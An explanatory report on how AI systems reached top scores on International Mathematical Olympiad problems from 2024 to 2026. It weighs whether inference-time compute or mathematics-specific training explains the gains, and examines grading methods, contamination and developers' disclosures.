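# Whether General-Purpose Language Models Solve Olympiad Mathematics Through Inference-Time Compute or Mathematics-Specific Training

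## Olympiad problems, reasoning models and the two explanations

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six problems and prove their solutions correct. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from a silver-medal score on its problems to full marks. From 2025, the successful systems included language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

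There are two competing explanations for that rise. The first is inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering a question. A model can use it to write a longer argument, make many separate attempts, or criticise and rewrite a draft. The second is mathematics-specific training, which uses data and rewards that developers chose to raise mathematical performance. If inference-time compute caused most of the rise, similar gains may be possible in any field where a general model can run for longer. If mathematics-specific training caused most of it, each new field needs its own problems and its own way of checking answers.

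### The contests

American students usually reach the IMO through two other contests, and AI researchers use all three to test models. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs both American contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number between 0 and 999. Its best scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems, lasts nine hours over two days and requires written proofs. Each USAMO problem is worth seven points, according to the AoPS Wiki's *United States of America Mathematical Olympiad*. *USAMO USAJMO 2024* (2024), the MAA's instruction sheet for that year, requires a proof of every claim for full credit.

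Under the *Regulations* (2025) of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants sit two three-problem papers on consecutive days, with four and a half hours for each, and may use only writing and drawing instruments. Each problem earns a whole number of points up to seven, so the maximum score is 42. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The organisers plan their difficulty to rise in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so Problems 3 and 6 usually separate the very best contestants. The IMO notes that in most years only a few of the 600-odd contestants solve every problem, and in some years nobody does.

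Medals depend on how the other contestants fared. The regulations cap the number of medals at half the field, unless two thirds of the Jury (the team leaders) vote for more, and set gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The Jury picks the exact lines after the contest. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, describes a procedure dating from 2015 in which Jury members vote on charts of medal numbers without seeing the scores behind them, so that nobody can vote for a line that suits their own team. The lines therefore move from year to year:

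| IMO | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from | Number of golds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 55 |

The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024), *IMO 2025 results* (2025) and *IMO 2026 results* (2026) give the medal cutoffs, and the medal counts come from Myers. A score of 30 points earned gold in 2024 but only silver in 2025. Five complete solutions earn 35 points, which was enough for gold in all three years, though it was exactly the cutoff in 2025. "Gold-medal level" therefore describes rank among that year's teenage contestants, and the points scored on each problem are more informative than the colour of the medal.

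### Why a proof is harder to mark and to train on

The AIME consists of final-answer problems, which are marked only on the answer. USAMO and IMO problems are proof problems, so the whole written argument is marked. At the IMO, team leaders and independent coordinators each assess a script against an approved marking scheme, then meet to agree on the score. The Jury settles any dispute they cannot otherwise resolve.

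In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 language models on contests from 2025, most of them shortly after the problems were released. To check final answers, they wrote a program that converts a formula into a standard form and compares it with the correct one. A language model gave a second opinion, and they checked by hand wherever it disagreed with the program. They found automatic marking inadequate for proofs, so they used expert graders. Because contests seldom publish their marking schemes, the graders first wrote their own, and two of them then independently marked each anonymised solution.

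A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of reasoning, since a model can reach it by spotting a pattern in small cases or by brute-force enumeration. In the MathArena tests, GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, averaged 95% on that year's AIME and 38% on that year's IMO. IMO problems are harder, which explains part of the gap. But the graders also found failures that checking answers against a key would miss, such as proofs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited nonexistent theorems.

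The difference is even larger for training. One common method has a model attempt many problems and rewards the successful attempts, which requires a quick and reliable way to judge them. For the AIME, a program can compare the model's answer with a stored integer. Advanced proof problems have no such simple check, and Ju and Dong (2026), in their survey *AI for Mathematics*, give this as the reason good training signals for them are hard to produce. One remedy is to write proofs as code in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can confirm every step, but a person or model must write the mathematics in Lean. Another is to have a second language model grade the proofs and accept that it will make mistakes. Human reviewers make mistakes too. Ju and Dong cite a result on the Busemann–Petty problem in geometry that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 1994 and that a 1999 paper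 showed to be false in dimension four.

### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities.

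Companies with leading commercial models publish little about how they do this. A useful exception is Olmo 3, a family of general-purpose models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for every stage of training.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. It adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of −log *p*(next token | tokens so far) over a large body of text, which makes the model assign higher probability to what people wrote. For Olmo 3, that text was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code.

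Mid-training continues with a smaller, more carefully chosen data mixture. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and the final stages, typically with more code, mathematics and instructions in the data. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say it aims to strengthen chosen abilities, including mathematics, while preserving general competence. One recipe in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises mathematics and code to about 70% of the data. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, including mathematics problems and written-out reasoning, and the next stage taught the model to handle long texts.

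In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example questions. It is still trained to predict the next token, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Many developers add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model writes several attempts at the same prompt, a check scores each one, and the weights are adjusted to make attempts that score above the group's average more probable. When the check is automatic, such as checking whether the final answer is correct, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes such a recipe for OLMo 2, a small general-purpose model from the previous generation. The first round covers school mathematics, competition mathematics and instruction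 following, and the second and final round covers only mathematics.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain uses more computation, and later steps can build on earlier ones.

Earlier chat models could also write out their steps, usually for a few lines or paragraphs. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards success at the end of a long chain of steps, and it may try an approach, find an error and start again before giving an answer. Later reasoning models followed the pattern of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before then scored under 10% on the February 2025 edition of HMMT, a demanding university-run contest for school students, and that scores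 rose sharply with o1 and its successors.

Reasoning models came out of a new kind of training, much of it on mathematics, and they also write far more per question. Because both changes arrived together, the models' success is not clear evidence that inference-time compute is responsible.

### Contamination

A model's test scores are weak evidence of its ability if its training data included the test problems or their solutions. This is called contamination. Balunovic and colleagues also use the term when developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on the test.

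To look for it, they compared each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contest, using the spread of human scores to correct for changes in difficulty. On the AIME, most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher in 2024 than expected from their 2025 results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less famous and so less likely to appear in training data. This is good circumstantial evidence that the AIME 2024 scores were partly due to memorization.

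A new IMO is about as clean a test as exists, because the regulations call for problems that no other contest has used and the organisers keep them secret until the exams are over. Even new problems can resemble existing ones, though. A search found 8 problems from AIME 2025 online in a similar form, mostly easy ones, and Balunovic and colleagues judged that these did not change the overall picture.

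Contamination also distorts experiments on training. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the mid-training data already contain the test, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as reinforcement learning with true ones. An experimenter would then credit the rewards for answers the model had already learned. They therefore removed overlaps between their reinforcement-learning problems and the earlier training data before studying the effects of reinforcement learning.

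### Four meanings of "general-purpose"

When a company announces that a general-purpose model has solved olympiad problems, it may be making any of four claims:

- The system writes its proofs in natural language and uses no formal proof language.
- The weights are the same ones that serve every other task, with no separate model for mathematics.
- Neither the training data nor the rewards gave mathematics special emphasis.
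- Nobody supplied contest-specific prompts or a search procedure built for such problems.

The IMO 2025 evaluation by Balunovic and colleagues combined general-purpose models with a specialized procedure. It tested six released models, including GPT-5, that wrote in natural language and had no separate weights for mathematics. The training of the closed models can't be inspected, but given what the open recipes contain, it would be surprising if any of the models had been trained without an emphasis on mathematics. Each model received a prompt for writing proofs, produced 32 proofs per problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Only the winning proof went to the human graders. GPT-5 scored 38% under this procedure. One grader who looked at some of the raw proofs guessed that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. That is one person's impression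 of a sample, but even if it is quite inaccurate, a good part of the score came from the tournament.

### What would count as an answer

Public results mostly compare the scores of models that have old training and spend little inference compute on each problem with the scores of models that have new training and spend much more. Because training and compute both differ, we can't tell from these results which of the two mattered.

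The Olmo models illustrate why the two explanations are hard to separate. On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model scored 0.9%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 78.1%. Between the two, the developers changed the pretraining data, added written-out reasoning to mid-training, extended the reinforcement learning (the last run alone added 21 days on 224 processors) and taught the model to write long chains of thought. It is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each change contributed to the 77-point gain.

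Researchers can separate the two effects by varying one factor while holding the other fixed. They can measure the effect of inference compute by giving a single checkpoint longer chains of reasoning, more attempts or more rounds of revision. They can measure the effect of mathematical training by training copies of one base model on different data and testing them all with the same budget and procedure. The causal questions are how much *S* rises with *C* at fixed *T*, how much it rises with *T* at fixed *C*, and how much each gain depends on the level of the other factor.

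That last dependence may account for the largest part of the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 4 points out of 42. Extra inference compute alone would raise its score to 8, extra mathematical training alone to 12, and both together to 35. Of the total gain of 31 points, compute by itself accounts for 4 and training by itself for 8. The remaining 19 appear only when both are present, so they can't be credited to either factor alone.

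There are good reasons to expect this interaction. Training affects how much a model writes. From the same base model, Ettinger and colleagues made a Think version that produces long reasoning and an Instruct version whose preference tuning deliberately favoured short replies. Training also limits how long a chain of thought can usefully be. OLMo 2 trained with a window of 4,096 tokens for question and answer together, while Olmo 3 can use about 65,000 after its long-context stage. A 30,000-token chain of thought is therefore usable on Olmo 3 but far longer than OLMo 2 was trained to handle. Finally, in a knockout tournament the model judges its own attempts, so generating 32 of them helps more if training has made the model good at telling sound proofs from unsound ones.

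The stages of training also interact. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models went through different kinds of mid-training and then the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Those whose mid-training text included added reasoning ended with substantially higher scores than those trained on the raw text. An experiment that varies only the last stage can therefore give different answers on different base models.

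The two factors also overlap somewhat, because computation used for inference in one system can help train the next. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include long synthetic reasoning traces, which a model generated using inference compute. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, since it consists largely of a model attempting problems.

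## Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The best AI score on the IMO's problems rose from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. In 2024 Google's system needed human translators and up to three days. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each had a model that wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. In 2026 Anthropic reported full marks for Claude Opus 5, a commercial general-purpose model, without tools or an external search procedure.

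In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from the announcements and press reports.

| Year | System | Score | Grader | Language and tools | Time | Mathematical training disclosed | Inference compute disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two mathematicians | Formal languages, human translators | Minutes to three days per problem | Systems built for mathematics | Running time only |
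| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35 | Three former IMO medallists | Natural language, no tools | Two 4.5-hour sessions | None specific to the IMO | "Hours" of thinking |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version (Google DeepMind) | 35 | IMO coordinators | Natural language | Within 4.5 hours | Theorem-proving data, corpus of solutions | Parallel thinking, no amount |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | 5 problems solved | Proof-checking program | Formal language | — | System built for formal proof | — |
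| 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 5 problems solved | Proof-checking program | Formal language | — | System built for formal proof | — |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public version (Google) | About 13 | MathArena's experts | Natural language | — | — | 32 drafts per graded proof |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | IMO | — | Within a set limit | — | — |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO | Reportedly ran Python | Within a set limit | — | — |
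| 2026 | Three Nemotron 3 Ultra checkpoints (NVIDIA) | 30 | IMO | Natural language, no tools | All proofs chosen within 100 minutes | Two checkpoints trained on proof problems, data released | 2.31 billion tokens |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | Three AI models, human experts on a sample | Natural language, no tools | — | General description only | At most 256,000 tokens per attempt |
| 2026 | Four models tested by Deedy Das | 42 each | AI agents | — | — | — | — |

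### 2024: four problems in formal languages

Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 problems with two programs built for mathematics. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems for 28 points, one point short of gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the proofs back. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions.

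The programs also ran far longer than the four and a half hours students get for each paper. According to DeepMind, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, they took minutes on one problem and up to three days on the others. The silver-medal score therefore came from both specialised training and a lot of inference compute.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, called medals a fickle measure of what a system can do, because humans and AI systems find different problems hard. AlphaProof solved one very hard problem in 2024, but it used a brute-force argument rather than an insight a mathematician would admire.

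### 2025: two scores of 35 in ordinary prose

A few months before the 2025 contest, general-purpose models were still bad at proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six USAMO problems soon after the March exam and had human experts grade the answers. Nearly all the models averaged under 5% of the points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, released around the same time, got about a quarter.

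That result was soon outdated. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, had solved a medium-hard problem from the same USAMO, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Epoch AI's analyst had already argued in the spring that available models had much of what such problems require and needed only minor improvements.

OpenAI announced its IMO score on 19 July. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces statements by two OpenAI researchers, Alexander Wei and Noam Brown. According to their statements, an experimental reasoning model solved five problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, working from the official problem statements without tools or internet access. Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" and denied using a narrow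 method built for the task. Brown said that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours, and that the new model's thinking was also more efficient.

This is the strongest statement from any developer in favour of the inference-time explanation, but the model could still have had a lot of mathematical training, since a general method can use mathematical data. Brown also said that the team had developed techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and he called IMO problems the perfect challenge for them. Neither he nor Wei described the problems used in training, so outsiders can't tell how many of them were proof problems. The model was separate from GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, and Wei said the company didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

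Google disclosed more. Luong and Lockhart list four additions that helped an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think reach the same score:

- parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering
- new reinforcement-learning techniques that could use more multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data
- access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems
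- general hints and tips on IMO problems in the model's instructions

Parallel thinking is inference-time compute, and the reinforcement learning is mathematics-specific training. The corpus is harder to classify because Luong and Lockhart don't specify whether Gemini trained on the solutions or could consult them while working. They also don't report a score with any one of the four removed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 35 points.

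Google described some of its mathematical training in its announcement, while OpenAI described its method in general terms and left out the data. This difference does not show that OpenAI succeeded without mathematical training.

### How hard the 2025 problems were

Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Epoch AI compared these results with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale called MOHS. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. He rated Problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal" and had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. He rated the hard problem that AlphaProof solved in 2024 at 40.

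The 2025 systems therefore never faced a problem rated between 25 and 50, where AlphaProof had its best success, so their extra seven points don't show that they were better at hard problems. The ratings are one expert's judgement, but the gap is wide enough that a modest error wouldn't change this conclusion.

Epoch AI's analyst thought the real advance was reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. He saw little in them that required a new kind of reasoning. On Problem 3, for example, the obvious thing to try is substituting prime numbers into the given condition, and it works.

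Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, who can see that removing one line from a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller copy of the same arrangement. No publicly available model solved it in MathArena's test. The two experimental models did, but they used paragraphs of algebra instead of the geometric observation, and the analyst guessed that they just needed more thinking time to find that route. If so, inference-time compute made up for a weakness in spatial reasoning. Nobody outside the companies could test this guess, because they could not run those models with less compute.

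### What public models could do with the same problems

The experimental models were far ahead of the publicly available models that MathArena tested. Tomorrow's World Today (2025) reports that none of the public models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, scored above 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Across four attempts, it solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5, where the MathArena team considered the remaining errors relatively minor.

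Balunovic and colleagues chose each of those attempts from 32 proofs by a knockout tournament, which Epoch AI estimates took 10 to 100 times the inference compute of a single answer. GPT-5 later scored 38%, or about 16 points, under the same procedure. With that method of selection, a large amount of extra sampling was not enough to bring the public models of mid-2025 near 35 points.

A verify-and-revise loop with no additional training may also have been enough to solve the first five problems. Huang and Yang, two researchers outside Google, reported doing this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI thought the claim supported the same conclusion as the other evidence, but noted that Huang and Yang hadn't preregistered the experiment and that nobody had independently verified it. According to a commenter in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online forum discussion, the prompts also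 suggested using induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. These hints are more specific than the general tips that Google describes, and they matter because choosing an approach is part of solving an olympiad problem.

Formal systems did about as well as the experimental language models in 2025. Aristotle, a formal proof system from the mathematics AI company Harmonic, solved the same five problems. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, reported that its Lean system Seed-Prover also proved five. Specialised training for formal proof was therefore still competitive, but a language model could now match it without a proof checker.

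### 2026: full marks

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, and seven of the 666 students earned full marks. On 22 July two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had also earned full marks. Huawei had entered Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social-media company known in English as RedNote, had entered dots-note-3.0. According to the Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu also said that the rules prohibited human intervention.

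Neither announcement does much to show which explanation is right, because the press accounts don't describe the training data or say how much computation was used. Xiaohongshu's model reportedly also wrote and ran Python programs. If so, it could test small cases far faster than a contestant working by hand, and its score isn't directly comparable with one earned without tools. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family and that the company promised to open-source it. If the company releases the weights, outside researchers could rerun the problems with more or less inference compute.

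NVIDIA published far more detail about an entry that scored lower. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the official entry, which earned 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned all seven points on each of Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and one point on each of Problems 3 and 6. The entry used three checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's general-purpose model. One was the released version, and the other two had further training on proof problems. The checkpoints wrote proofs in natural language, and a verify-and-revise loop checked and improved them without outside tools.

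NVIDIA's figures show that a time limit is a poor measure of inference-time compute. On each day, its system selected the proofs it would submit, six in all, within 100 minutes of the session's start. Finding them took about 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours, equivalent to one processor running for about two months. That implies an average of more than 400 processors at once. Google and OpenAI reported finishing within the students' time in 2025, but they put no comparable limit on computation. A drop from three days to four and a half hours therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the newer systems computed less.

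More computation raised the score of NVIDIA's system only slightly. The contest run used 2.31 billion tokens, including those spent on rounds already under way when the system found the proofs it submitted, and the score had stopped rising well before the deadline. Moshkov and colleagues then let the search continue. After almost eight and a half hours, it produced a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, but Problem 3 didn't improve. The continued search used another 610 million tokens and raised the score by three unofficial points, with no change in training. This is only one run on two very hard problems, but it is direct evidence that a system can reach a level where more of the same search brings only slow improvement.

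### Claude Opus 5 without tools or search

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company gave the model each problem and told it to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. The model had no tools, no other program organised its work, and each attempt could use at most 256,000 tokens. If an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic tried again with the model set to think less, and one of the solutions needed such a retry.

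The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, and the graders accepted all 24. This is more impressive than one perfect set of six because the score didn't depend on a lucky attempt or on selecting the best solutions. The model's knowledge cutoff was May 2026 and the contest was in July, so it can't have learned the solutions in training.

Opus 5's 24 solutions could have used at most about 6 million tokens in total, not counting repeated attempts. That is roughly 1% of what NVIDIA's system generated before it had its six submitted proofs, and Opus 5 scored 12 points more. Computation per token varies between models, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 5, but each of its tokens would need about a hundred times as much computation as one of Nemotron's for the two systems to have used the same amount.

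The difference between the two results must therefore come largely from the models themselves. This counts against the idea that a high score mainly requires an enormous search during the exam, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 needed little mathematical training. Anthropic describes the training data only as a mixture of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and says it then trained the model to be a good assistant. The company also reports that Opus 5 is better at mathematical reasoning than the previous version, but doesn't explain where the improvement came from.

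Opus 5 is general-purpose in that it writes in natural language, Anthropic sells it for other work, and it needed no olympiad search procedure. Whether its training gave mathematics special emphasis is unknown. It also used inference-time compute, since Anthropic ran it at maximum effort and allowed it 256,000 tokens, enough for a book-length chain of thought.

Other tests suggest that several models matched Opus 5. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. The OpenAI score comes from Das, not OpenAI.

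General-purpose models still varied widely in their scores. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a test of eight models by Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for a few cents' worth of computation, GLM 5.2 scored 21, and the small model Qwen 3.6 35B A3B scored 16, the same as the median student. The exact scores deserve some caution because Cline has a product to promote, but the spread is large enough to show that a recent general-purpose model doesn't automatically do well on the IMO.

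### What each kind of grading establishes

Official grading is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but it provides almost no information about how a system produced them. Luong and Lockhart report that IMO coordinators marked Google's 2025 solutions by the same criteria as students' scripts, but that the IMO's review didn't cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, as saying that the IMO couldn't validate the amount of compute, the absence of human involvement or "whether the results can be reproduced". One would need that information to tell whether inference-time compute or mathematics-specific training explains the results.

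The 2025 review may not have followed the normal procedure closely. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Students' scripts go through the full coordination process, which uses confidential marking schemes. The post doesn't name the companies, so it doesn't directly contradict Google's account, and it doesn't claim that any mark was wrong.

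The IMO did not officially grade OpenAI's solutions in 2025. The Sizzle, a technology newsletter, reports that the company declined to join the official process. OpenAI instead chose three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and settled on a score only when they all agreed. They did not have the IMO's confidential marking schemes.

This probably made little difference to the score. Marking schemes matter most for incomplete proofs, but OpenAI claimed five complete solutions and no points for the sixth problem. Both companies also published their proofs, so anyone with the necessary mathematics can check the 35 points without trusting either company. A reader in the forum discussion examined the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for them, despite OpenAI's odd, clipped prose.

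Grading by language models is less reliable on the problems where it matters most. NVIDIA's verifier estimated its system's score at about 32 points during the contest, and a separate jury of models later reached about the same figure, but the official score was 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each proof. Since the two sets agreed, adding more judges of the same kind might not have exposed the mistake.

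This weakens Das's results in particular. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that agents based on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, graded all four systems in his results, including one from Anthropic. A system needs correct proofs of the hardest problems to score the full 42 points, so graders that tend to miss errors in those proofs could give 42 to a system that earned less.

Anthropic took more precautions with Opus 5. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the company checked it against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models then judged each proof separately, and a proof passed only if all three accepted it. Human experts also marked one preselected solution to each problem and gave each 7 out of 7. Their marks support the score of 42 for one complete set of solutions, although Anthropic organised the grading. Only the models graded the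 other 18 solutions.

A formal proof requires much less trust than one written in ordinary language, since the main remaining risk is that somebody translated the problem incorrectly and the system proved a different statement. An expert can check the translated statement, which is short, instead of pages of argument.

No method of grading can correct for results that companies do not publish. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes the IMO as saying that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on that year's problems. The IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, but the coordinator recalled no formal agreement or rules governing AI participation in 2025. A company could withhold a poor score, so we can't determine from the published results what share of the systems that attempted the problems did well.

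## Four views of what produced the results

Grading can't show what caused these results, so people have based their arguments on developers' statements about their methods, other contests and the history of AI research. They have proposed four explanations: general reinforcement learning with longer thinking, training aimed at mathematics, ability that models already had after pretraining, and late specialisation of a broad model. These explanations overlap, and some researchers' remarks support more than one.

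### General reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, the core team behind OpenAI's 2025 IMO score, have made the fullest case that general methods are enough. They explained their approach in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei said the final push for the IMO took only a couple of months, although it depended on the work of OpenAI's pretraining, reinforcement-learning and inference teams.

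Their approach was partly a reaction to earlier projects. Brown had worked on AI for poker, and he and Wei had worked on AI for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Those projects took years, and Brown no longer thought it worth the time to develop a system that could do only one task. Hsu said "there's nothing that's very bespoke to IMO here", and Brown said that OpenAI had used, or planned to use, all of the IMO techniques in other systems. These techniques covered longer thinking, parallel computation and tasks whose results are hard to verify.

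The team avoided Lean for the same reason. Wei argued that informal reasoning applies to far more problems than anyone can formalise, so a method that works on ordinary written proofs has wider uses. Neither he nor Brown claimed that informal proof had overtaken formal proof. Brown expected general models to use Lean as a tool, much as human mathematicians do.

In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu gave the most direct account of what inference-time compute added. Towards the end of the project, the team increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, which brought "surprising gains". When Wei graded the answers from one long evaluation on an internal test set, Hsu began to believe a gold-medal score was within reach.

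Inference compute may not have been the only thing that changed. Hsu was answering a question about how the team trained the model, and she didn't say whether the weights stayed the same while the thinking time grew. If reinforcement learning was also rewarding longer chains of thought during those weeks, training contributed to the gains too.

Wei had another reason to stress thinking time. He ranked mathematical tasks by how long they take a talented person: a second or two for a grade-school problem, about 10 minutes for an AIME problem, 90 minutes for an IMO problem and perhaps 1,500 hours for a research breakthrough. The team also found that its model did better on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, than on IMO problems. The Putnam requires somewhat more knowledge but allows less time per problem, so the model was probably limited mainly by its ability to sustain a long argument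 and less by its knowledge of mathematics.

By the team's account, however, more computation helped with some kinds of difficulty and not with others. Hsu said they "threw a lot of compute" at Problem 6, and the model eventually reported that it had no answer. Wei thought hard combinatorics problems need leaps of insight, while models are better at problems that break into many smaller steps.

#### The argument from programming contests

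A model trained narrowly for the IMO should do badly in other fields. OpenAI tested this in August 2025 at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Its system ranked sixth when placed among the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI had trained a custom model for the contest in previous years but this time used an ensemble of general-purpose models. Brown said the best of them was the model that had earned the IMO score.

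The next month OpenAI entered the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of university students compete. Its ensemble solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. OpenAI credited GPT-5 with 11 of the solutions in a statement that Willison reproduces. An experimental reasoning model solved the hardest problem, on the ninth submission, and chose which solutions to submit. OpenAI said it hadn't trained any model specifically for the ICPC.

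There is also some evidence of shared methods. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the same reinforcement-learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) reports that the system also helped train a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours and came second in a programming contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder.

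These results are good evidence against the narrowest kind of specialisation, since a model that could only write olympiad proofs would fail at programming. They are much weaker evidence that mathematical training was unimportant. AI companies train their models heavily on both mathematics and code, which could explain why one model does well in both kinds of contest. A company that promises not to train specifically for the ICPC can still train on thousands of other programming problems.

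The ICPC models could also run and test their code before submitting it. A model writing a proof in ordinary prose has no such check, which is what made the IMO score surprising. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems but earned only 38% on the IMO 2025 problems in the MathArena test. The two contests differ in difficulty, but these results suggest that a model good at contest programming isn't necessarily good at writing proofs.

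#### The bitter lesson

OpenAI's approach fits a well-known argument about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that across 70 years of research, general methods that use computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". He reasoned that researchers who treat their computing budget as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge to it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within slightly more time than a typical project lasts, a general method can use so much more of it that the added knowledge no longer matters.

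Sutton's essay is a strong argument against writing olympiad techniques into a program by hand, but it doesn't favour longer thinking over mathematical training. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies the methods Sutton has in mind as search and learning. A model that tries many approaches to a problem is searching, and one trained by reinforcement learning on a million mathematics problems is learning, so the argument supports both. It is also about which methods win eventually, so it can't establish what produced a particular score in 2025.

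#### General techniques and undisclosed data

OpenAI's case is weakest where it infers from general techniques that the training was general too. In a post after the announcement, Brown wrote that the recent progress on general reasoning had "involved collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". Wei's team at OpenAI is called MathGen. Both facts are compatible with what the researchers said about their techniques, but they make it hard to believe that mathematics was just one subject among many.

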